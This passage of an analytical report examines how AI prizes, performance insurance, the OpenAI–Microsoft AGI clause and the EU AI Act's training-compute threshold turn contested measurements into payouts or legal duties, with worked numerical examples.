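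Four teams passed the 85% threshold in 2026 and shared the $150,000 prize, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, far enough above the threshold that luck is an unlikely explanation. The June terms had promised the $150,000 to the "first eligible solution", but it isn't clear what "first" means when the private scores come out together after the deadline. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) links Chen's Grand Prize to the 91.25% score, although the June terms awarded the Grand Prize for the write-up.

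A newer contest, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, offers $700,000 for a score of 100% on a set of interactive games whose rules the program has to discover. The best entry in 2026 reached 72.56%, so the money carries over to the next contest. Outside the contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard setup. If such models could enter, who won the prize would depend on what surrounding software the rules allowed. They would also need a far larger budget. The standard test of the earlier GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

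### The Konwinski Prize

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, offered $1 million for an open-source AI that scores above 90% on a new version of SWE-bench (Konwinski, 2024, *konwinski prize*). The benchmark tests whether a model can fix real problems that users have reported in software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The original SWE-bench publishes its test problems, and most models learn from GitHub, so the answers easily end up in training data. Konwinski's choice of a new version is a stronger defence against this than secrecy.

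Konwinski's solution was to collect the test problems after the submission deadline, so that entrants couldn't train on them and the organiser's staff couldn't leak them beforehand. Entrants could still, in principle, plant problems on GitHub that their submitted programs can fix. That would be difficult if the organiser used only popular projects, where independent maintainers decide which fixes to accept.

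Collecting a new test takes time. The first round of the K Prize closed in March 2025 with 616 teams. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) gives June 11 as the planned date for announcing winners, but the results became public in July. Konwinski accepted no new entries between the close and the planned announcement. New problems also make it hard to keep the threshold constant, because 90% may be easier to reach on one batch than on the next.

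Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won the first round and $50,000 by solving 7.5% of the problems, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. The fresh problems don't fully explain the low score, because the programs also ran offline with limited computing power. Konwinski said in *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* that the largest AI companies would have scored differently with their biggest models. To estimate fairly how much training on the answers had raised earlier scores, one would have to run the same models, with the same computing power, on old and new problems.

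### Insurance against a falling score

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold an insurance product called aiSure since 2018. A typical customer sells an AI system and guarantees its performance to buyers. If the system falls short and the seller owes them compensation, Munich Re covers the cost. Its specialists first examine the model to estimate how likely it is to fall short. The measure and threshold depend on what the system does, because a missed fraud and a misread medical image are different kinds of error.

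Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a different policy in 2025 with underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. It covers legal costs and damages when a customer or another outside party sues over harm from an underperforming AI tool. The Financial Times reported that year that the policy would pay only if the insurer judged that the model had fallen below its initial level of performance, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%.

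The 95% and 85% figures are not enough to settle a claim. The parties also need to agree on who carries out the second measurement, which questions it uses and what period it covers. An insurer that assesses the model itself has a financial incentive to find that the model is fine.

Suppose a company guarantees that its chatbot is 95% accurate, and its insurance policy pays if the chatbot later scores below 90% on a test. The chatbot scores 85%. On a 20-question test, that means three mistakes, and a chatbot that is still 95% accurate would make at least three about 7.5% of the time. On a 100-question test, it means 15 mistakes, and a 95% accurate chatbot would make at least that many less than once in 7,000 tests.

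The table gives the chance that the policy pays out when a chatbot has not changed and when its true accuracy has dropped to 85%.

| Questions in the test | True accuracy still 95% | True accuracy now 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.5% | 60% |
| 100 | 1% | 90% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | 99.9% |

With a 20-question test, a company whose chatbot has become much worse has a 40% chance of receiving nothing. The larger tests are far more reliable, but someone has to mark each of the 500 answers, and for a chatbot that often takes a person who knows the subject.

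Even a very large test can give the wrong result if it uses the wrong questions. Suppose the chatbot gets 98% of simple questions right and 78% of difficult ones. On a test with 15% difficult questions, it scores 95%. On a test with 65% difficult questions, it scores 85%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. The policyholder would prefer the second test and the insurer the first. The problem can arise even if neither cheats, because customers may start asking harder questions. The policy has to specify whether the guarantee covers the original mix of questions or whatever customers ask.

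The length of the measurement period can also determine whether the policy pays. If a model's accuracy is normally 95% and a faulty update cuts it to 65% for one month, the average is 85% for that quarter, which triggers a payment, but 92.5% for the year, which does not.

A policyholder can also profit from an inflated starting score. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 90% scores 95% or more on about 6% of 100-question tests, so a policyholder that runs ten tests has a 45% chance of getting at least one such score to show the insurer. If the insurer accepts that score as the starting point, a later 100-question test will come out below 90% about 42% of the time, even if the chatbot hasn't declined. The insurer therefore has good reason to run the first test itself or have someone independent do it.

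### Paying on a reading or on a loss

Contracts that pay on a measurement have a longer history in disaster insurance. A catastrophe bond passes the risk of a disaster to investors. They put up money, which a separate company holds safely, and earn interest on it. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer or government that arranged the bond receives some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends.

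Some catastrophe bonds pay according to the losses the insurer can prove, much as ordinary insurance does. Others pay on a physical reading, such as wind speed or the air pressure at the centre of a hurricane, which is lower in stronger storms. These bonds can pay before anyone has inspected the damaged buildings, and the two sides have much less to argue about because they don't need to agree what a ruined house was worth or whether wind or flooding destroyed it.

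The parties still need to agree on the reading. Mexico had such a bond when Hurricane Patricia struck in October 2015. Half of a $100 million portion was due if the pressure at landfall was 932 millibars or lower, and all of it if the pressure reached a second, lower threshold. The US National Hurricane Center first estimated 920 millibars, but its final report, more than three months later, put the figure at 932. Mexico received $50 million, and would have received nothing if the figure had been one millibar higher. The bond's payment was based on the corrected figure, whereas Kalshi's leaderboard contract disregards later corrections. Waiting for the correction made the payment more accurate but reduced the speed that makes these bonds attractive.

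A payout based on a correct reading may still not match the actual loss, a problem known as *basis risk*. Jamaica experienced this with a $150 million bond that the World Bank issued for it in 2024. Hurricane Beryl damaged homes and crops on the island that July, but its central pressure was not low enough to trigger a payment. The bond paid in full after the much stronger Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025.

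More accurate instruments would not have triggered Jamaica's bond during Beryl, because the storm's true pressure, like the measured pressure, was above the threshold. The bond's payout depended on the storm's strength, but Jamaica's loss also depended on much else, including where people lived and how well their houses were built. Similarly, a larger test can measure a chatbot's accuracy very precisely without measuring the losses its mistakes cause.

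Suppose the insured chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year and a wrong answer costs its owner $20 on average. If its accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, it would give 10,000 more wrong answers, costing the owner $200,000. A policy that pays $20,000 for each percentage point lost would cover this exactly. But if most of the extra mistakes were harmless, the owner would make a profit. If one led to a $1 million lawsuit, the policy would cover only a fraction of the loss.

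A policy that paid only for losses caused by the decline would avoid that mismatch, but the owner would have to show which losses those were. At 85% accuracy the chatbot gives 15,000 wrong answers a year, about 5,000 of which would have occurred without the decline. If a customer sues over one wrong answer, there is a two-thirds chance that the decline caused it, but the owner probably could not prove whether it did.

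Armilla's policy avoids that question by requiring both a fall in performance and a legal claim before it pays. This prevents payment to someone who has lost nothing, but it also leaves some real losses uncovered. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time will sometimes make such a mistake even if its performance has not fallen, so an airline with this kind of cover could lose a case and receive nothing.

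Requiring a real loss is more important for AI insurance than for hurricane insurance. If a policy paid on the score alone, a chatbot's owner might be able to collect by picking hard questions or delaying repairs before a test. A government insured against hurricanes can't lower the air pressure in a storm, and the National Hurricane Center has no financial stake in its estimate.

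## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019, rights worth billions of dollars between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI that can do most kinds of work better than people. A hurricane bond pays when a neutral agency reports air pressure below an agreed figure, but no instrument measures AGI, and at first OpenAI's own board had the power to decide. The companies rewrote the clause more than once, removing its main financial effect in April 2026, and OpenAI never announced a finding under it.

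Most of the contract was confidential. The two companies published short summaries, journalists reported further terms from documents and unnamed sources, and a trial in 2026 made some of the original documents public.

### The 2019 licence

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It needed far more money for computing than a nonprofit could easily raise, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI (2019) announced that it intended to cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft could sell products built on OpenAI's work until AGI arrived, but would have no right to AGI itself.

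The 36-page contract, which became a trial exhibit in 2026, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (Techyes, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, uses almost the same wording (quoted in Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the first agreements gave his company no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026).

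Almost every word of that definition is open to dispute. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones, and "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Suppose an AI beats people at all office work and no manual work, and that office work takes up 45% of working hours but earns 60% of wages. The AI then outperforms people at most work as measured by wages, but not by hours. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure such performance before the AI is widely used, which legal or ethical concerns might delay. For example, if an AI could do a doctor's job but wasn't allowed to practise, there would be no record of it outperforming doctors.

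OpenAI has described AGI in different ways. In its 2019 announcement, it described a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. An AI that knew law, medicine and physics that well but needed someone to direct it hour by hour would fit this description, but it would not be "highly autonomous", as the contract requires. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) shortened the definition to AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without specifying at what.

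The nonprofit's board was supposed to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and it was not neutral. An early finding would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft, while Microsoft gained from a late finding or none. The board could easily have manipulated the finding, since it only had to choose the reading of the definition that suited OpenAI. But OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for money and supercomputers, and Microsoft could have sued over a declaration it considered false.

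Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a finding of AGI, also had some influence over who sat on the board that would make it. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then reinstated him within days under a new board. Messages in court filings that GeekWire examined show Altman discussing possible directors with Nadella and other Microsoft executives, who rejected some of the candidates. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director.

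### A threshold in dollars

Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 reportedly came with another test, which neither company has published. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under these documents, AGI would be reached when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion. A later article by the same site, summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, called the test "Sufficient AGI" and gave a figure of $92 billion for Microsoft alone. Evidence at the trial supports that figure, though not the test itself, because a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion.

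The reported clause required OpenAI's board to find that the AI was capable of producing the profits, and Microsoft had to approve the method for working that out. Actual earnings, which the clause didn't require, would have been far easier to audit than intelligence because an accountant can check them. The reports also don't say over what period the profits would count. A system that could earn $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in twenty years, but it would have to earn $20 billion a year to get there in five. If Microsoft could reject any method that used a long period, its right of approval was close to a veto.

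Even if audited perfectly, profit would have been a poor test of AGI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took this as proof that it had built AGI. An AI that outperformed people at most work might also earn its developer little if competitors sold similar systems cheaply. The test could also have taken many years to satisfy. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

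The test makes more sense as a rule about repayment. OpenAI's investors had accepted a cap on their returns, and under this test Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay it in full. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining". A footnote in the 2023 memo described a 20% annual increase in the cap starting in 2025. A threshold tied to that cap would climb from $92 billion to about $191 billion after four increases, so OpenAI could have improved its systems every year without getting any closer to it.

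### Musk asks a court to find AGI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued it in a California state court in February 2024. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) asked the court to rule that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful released model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a model that OpenAI was reportedly developing. Musk also had an interest in the outcome, since he had founded a competing AI company, xAI, the year before.

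Much of Musk's evidence consisted of test scores. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam and in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test, and had scored 77% on an exam for sommeliers. He also cited Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete version of AGI.

This evidence falls well short of the contract's definition. The bar exam tests only a small part of a lawyer's work, none of the scores measured autonomy, and an incomplete version of AGI is presumably not yet AGI. Musk's complaint relied on a looser definition of AGI, a machine with human-like intelligence for a wide variety of tasks.

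Musk's complaint acknowledged that the licence left OpenAI's board to decide whether the company had reached AGI. But it argued that the directors who joined after November 2023 lacked expertise in AI and could not judge independently. The concern was reasonable, given Microsoft's part in choosing them. However, if a court had taken this decision away from the board, it would have needed its own test of AGI.

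No court did so. Musk withdrew the state case in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. When it came to trial in 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reassured jurors that "this isn't a technical case", as The Information reported, and stopped both sides from detailing the risks of AGI. The main issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. In May the jurors found that Musk had waited too long to bring that claim and another for unjust enrichment, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). They did not have to decide what AGI was or whether OpenAI had built it.

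### The expert panel

By mid-2025, each company wanted something the other could refuse. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm, while Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and extend its rights beyond 2030. According to The Decoder, they discussed replacing AGI as the threshold with "artificial superintelligence", a more advanced level of AI that would have taken longer to reach.

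The agreement OpenAI and Microsoft announced on October 28, 2025 kept AGI as the trigger but required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). This addressed the worst weakness of the 2019 version, which let one side make the finding alone. The arrangement resembled expert determination, a contract procedure in which a named expert or panel settles a technical question.

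The announcement left out most of the details such a procedure needs. TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* pointed out that nobody knew who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or how they would decide. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* added that AGI had no clear definition and that the panel had no public standard to apply. Neither company has published the panel's membership, standard of proof or timetable, or any route of appeal.

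Each of these gaps could have been worth a lot of money. OpenAI pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and under the new terms the payments had to continue until the panel verified AGI. The lack of a published deadline therefore favoured Microsoft. If OpenAI's revenue were $3 billion a month, each month of deliberation would bring Microsoft another $600 million. Having no published limit on repeat declarations favoured OpenAI, because the panel might wrongly approve one of them. If the chance of wrongful approval were 10% for each declaration and the panel's errors were independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in three declarations would be 27%. A stricter standard of proof would reduce false triggers, but the panel would also reject more true declarations.

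Independent members might also have been hard to find. Esposito and Zhang observe that most benchmark producers have some tie to the developers they evaluate, and the same is probably true of many people qualified to recognise AGI.

The announced terms also allowed only OpenAI to start the process. If OpenAI had built AGI but preferred not to declare it, perhaps to avoid alarming regulators, the panel would have had nothing to verify, and Microsoft would have had little reason to object.

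On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new investments from Amazon and others. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved "remains the same" (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not include the definition.

### Fixed dates replace the finding

The October 2025 agreement also made less depend on the panel. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI, whatever the panel found. Its access to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. With a fixed end date, there is less to gain from influencing the finding as the date approaches. A finding at the end of 2027 would have ended Microsoft's research access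 three years early, while one at the end of 2029 would have ended it one year early.

Accounts seem to conflict on whether the earlier contract already contained such a date. An unnamed source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Nadella testified that Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI technology only through the 2025 restructuring. His account is the better evidence because he was under oath and knew the contract.

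The largest remaining stake was the revenue share, which had no announced end date apart from the panel's finding. If OpenAI's revenue averaged $50 billion a year, a finding two years sooner would save it $20 billion. By comparison, a Microsoft executive testified that his company had so far collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through the whole relationship, as reported by Quartz (2026). Microsoft's licence would also stop being exclusive once OpenAI reached AGI. However, one term gave Microsoft a reason to want an earlier declaration, because until OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft faced limits on the training compute of any AGI it developed with OpenAI's technology.

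On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. GeekWire cites a report in The Information that the cap is $38 billion, which a 20% share would reach at $190 billion of revenue. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but became non-exclusive immediately, so the exclusivity ended without requiring OpenAI to reach AGI.

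| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What a finding would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023 test (press reports) | Ability to generate investors' maximum returns | OpenAI's board, using a method Microsoft approved | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | No definition published | OpenAI declared, the panel verified | Revenue share, exclusivity and access to research |
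| April 2026 | AGI not mentioned | No role for the panel mentioned | Neither the revenue share nor the licence to models and products |

Microsoft's April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* called the phrase an apparent reference to the clause. Willison's conclusion is sound for the revenue share. It is less certain for Microsoft's access to research, because the announcement doesn't address that access and the companies have not published the amended contract. A finding of AGI before the end of 2030 might still end that access early.

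### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026 The Information reported that Amazon was negotiating a similar condition. According to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock-market listing. OpenAI would again have gained from an early finding that it had reached AGI, because it would have received money sooner.

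The signed deal confirms only part of this. Amazon announced that the $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". In its securities filing, Amazon said it could buy the remaining shares at any time, but had to buy all of them once OpenAI met specified milestones or listed its shares in the United States. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* found that the milestones are hidden in the public version.

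Some journalists guessed that the hidden milestone was AGI. GeekWire disagreed because Altman had told CNBC that OpenAI was not doing "new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That remark doesn't settle the matter, because it is about deals that AGI would end, and reaching AGI would supposedly have met Amazon's condition rather than ended its deal.

The condition no longer matters because Amazon has paid. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* cites a filing of July 31, 2026. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) gives the amounts as $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June, and notes that OpenAI had not listed and that no milestone is mentioned in the filing. If OpenAI had reached the milestone, Amazon would have had five business days to buy all the shares. The two-part payment suggests that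 Amazon bought at least some of them by choice, although those five days could have straddled the end of June. Either way, the payment is not evidence that OpenAI reached AGI.

### Control of AGI and the problem of proof

According to The Decoder, the original clause was meant to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. Reuters suggests that the concession was probably easy for Microsoft to make in 2019, when AGI was a more abstract idea. A fixed end date for the licence could not have served the same purpose. If AGI had arrived in 2026, a licence running through 2032 would have given Microsoft access to it for about six years.

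A test score chosen in 2019 would also have been a poor substitute, because AI systems have since passed average human scores on tests of visual reasoning, English and competition mathematics, and people still argue about AGI. The case for a vague term is that it let a board with a duty to the nonprofit's mission respond to developments that nobody in 2019 knew how to describe.

That only works if both companies accept the board's judgement, and their leaders disagreed widely about what counts as AGI. Altman said in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Nadella had dismissed the idea of a company claiming its own AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as the real test. OpenAI could therefore have declared AGI and Microsoft could have denied it, even if they agreed on all the facts.

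Reuters contrasts the clause with biotech mergers, where an extra payment may depend on whether the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date, and with catastrophe bonds, whose payouts depend on wind speed. In those deals, someone outside the contract produces a result that both sides can check. The clause compared less well after OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it no longer thought of AGI as a single moment and now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. A contract can set a threshold on a gradual scale, as a pass mark does, but the parties must first agree on the scale.

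The objection that nobody could adjudicate the term is therefore convincing for the 2019 wording, but weaker when applied to every possible AGI clause. The companies could have listed a few hundred occupations, had outside professionals compare the AI's work with that of experienced people without knowing which was which, and specified the share of occupations in which the AI's work had to be judged better. Such a test would be slow and expensive and would cover less than the Charter's definition, but a panel could apply it.

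Even without a workable test for AGI, the clause gave OpenAI bargaining power. OpenAI refused to drop it while Microsoft was withholding approval for the restructuring. In October 2025 Microsoft supported the restructuring in the same agreement that gave it rights to post-AGI models. Under the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of the restructured company as long as it holds a special class of shares. But the nonprofit can no longer rely on a finding of AGI to keep OpenAI's models from Microsoft before the licence ends in 2032.

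## Training-compute thresholds in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, ties legal duties to training compute, which a developer can calculate before it trains a model, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft never published a way to measure AGI. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if it takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. This is a *rebuttable presumption*, which stands until the affected party disproves it.

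The model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive) and take on extra safety duties. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies these rules. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

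A lower threshold helps decide which models count as general-purpose. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its consultation draft had suggested 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records. The Commission raised the figure because several of the models on which it had based the lower one were non-commercial research projects.

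### Estimating training compute

Providers may use any method of estimation, and the guidelines describe two. One works from the design of the model. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a large model that uses all its parameters on every token, this gives

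C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the threshold.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula would overstate their compute. If the same model used 40 billion parameters per token, training it would take roughly 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

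The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that speed it achieves. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second each (close to the speed the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100) together perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 65 days and passes 10^25 FLOP on its 19th day.

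The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. This margin hardly matters for a report of 3.6 × 10^25, because even the lowest true value, about 2.5 × 10^25, is far above the threshold. But a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and still have met the accuracy requirement.

Near the threshold, one uncertain input can determine whether a model exceeds it. If the 16,000 chips run for 19 days, training uses 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 9.7 × 10^24 at 37%. A provider that believes the true figure is 40% is not allowed to report 37%, and it has to document its assumptions. But an outsider without the training logs would struggle to show which figure the provider believed.

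The European Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. The table shows how this rule applies to synthetic data (training material that an AI generates) and distillation (training a model to imitate another, usually larger one).

| Computing | Must the provider count it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
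| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges in or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

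The last exclusion can be large. A provider that saves memory by recalculating intermediate results may do up to a third more arithmetic. A count based on chip activity includes all of this extra work, but the provider can choose to leave it out of its estimate.

### Notice and rebuttal

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts. The company with the 65-day run therefore can't wait until day 19 to notify. Its notice has to give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it.

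A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP has to keep monitoring the model's cumulative training compute. If pre-training takes 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and later fine-tuning adds 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the provider has to notify the Commission.

Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source models in this class lose their exemptions from some paperwork.

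The evaluations must follow standardised protocols, but by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested formal standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Providers can rely on a voluntary code of practice instead. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the code for demanding measurable risk levels without enough practical guidance on how to use them.

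When a provider gives notice, it can contest the presumption under Article 52(2) by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, since Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them. The Commission treats that definition as a moving standard, so the argument gets easier as competitors improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the leaders in 2023 and be far behind them now.

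The Commission asks a provider seeking an exemption to support its case with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training isn't finished. Low scores help that case, so the provider could gain by testing the model with poor prompts or submitting a pessimistic forecast. The Commission can reverse an exemption that rested on incomplete or misleading information, and it has been able to evaluate models itself since August 2026.

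Filing an argument doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the Commission accepts it, they end when the provider is told of the decision. The guidelines set no deadline for deciding, so delay can prolong the provider's duties. A provider therefore has no reason to file a weak argument just to gain time.

The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still poses risks that need continuous assessment. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must have high-impact capabilities and also present a systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines separately. This reading would help the provider of a capable model that reaches few people and poses little threat, but only the EU's Court of Justice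 can settle whether it is correct.

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also apply the duties to a general-purpose model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of users and the model's access to tools, and only one of the criteria concerns compute. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

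### Enforcement and the unchanged threshold

These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not penalise anyone until a year later. It can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92) and order safety measures or a recall (Article 93). Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

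Suppose a provider with a turnover of €1 billion could save €5 million by understating its compute. The maximum fine is €30 million, so if the Commission imposed it in full, lying would be unprofitable if the chance of detection were above one in six. It is uncertain whether the real chance is that high. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers technical discussions with providers and will use its formal powers where those fail.

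*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to ten years in total. A provider that lies about its training compute could therefore still be fined long after the model is obsolete.

The threshold had not changed as of September 2026, when *Beyond Training* (2026) listed 10^25 as in force. The EU amended the AI Act that year with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, but the provisions on general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

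Article 51(3) empowers the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported the technical case for a change.

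The Commission's priorities for 2026 include a review of the threshold, but work on the criteria for systemic risk is a low priority, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had not yet committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that observers expected tens of models to cross 10^25 within months. If most of those models are well behind the most advanced ones, their providers will have grounds to request an exemption that is described in the law as exceptional.

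### Routes to a lower count

A developer that finds a way to train a good model with less compute lowers both its costs and the compute counted toward the threshold. It would want to do this even without the law, so this is legitimate efficiency, even if it leaves a powerful model below the threshold. Avoidance is a choice that makes sense only because the threshold exists. The same technique can be efficiency or avoidance, depending on why the company uses it.

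Companies usually distill large models into small ones because small ones are cheaper to run. Suppose a company uses the 400-billion-parameter model to train a 40-billion-parameter one on 15 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model doesn't count toward the small model's total. If the large model generated 5 trillion of the tokens and the company keeps them private, generating them adds about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total of 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP is still below the threshold.

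The guidelines leave this route open for a company that distils a competitor's model, but are less clear when one company makes both models. The European Commission regards everything a provider does after a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as a technique that makes it hard to say where one model ends. A distilled version of a provider's own model might therefore have the same duties as its parent. Yet the exclusion for parent models applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which seems to allow the provider to count the distilled model's compute separately. A provider could reasonably defend either interpretation, and would have an incentive to choose the second to avoid the parent's duties.

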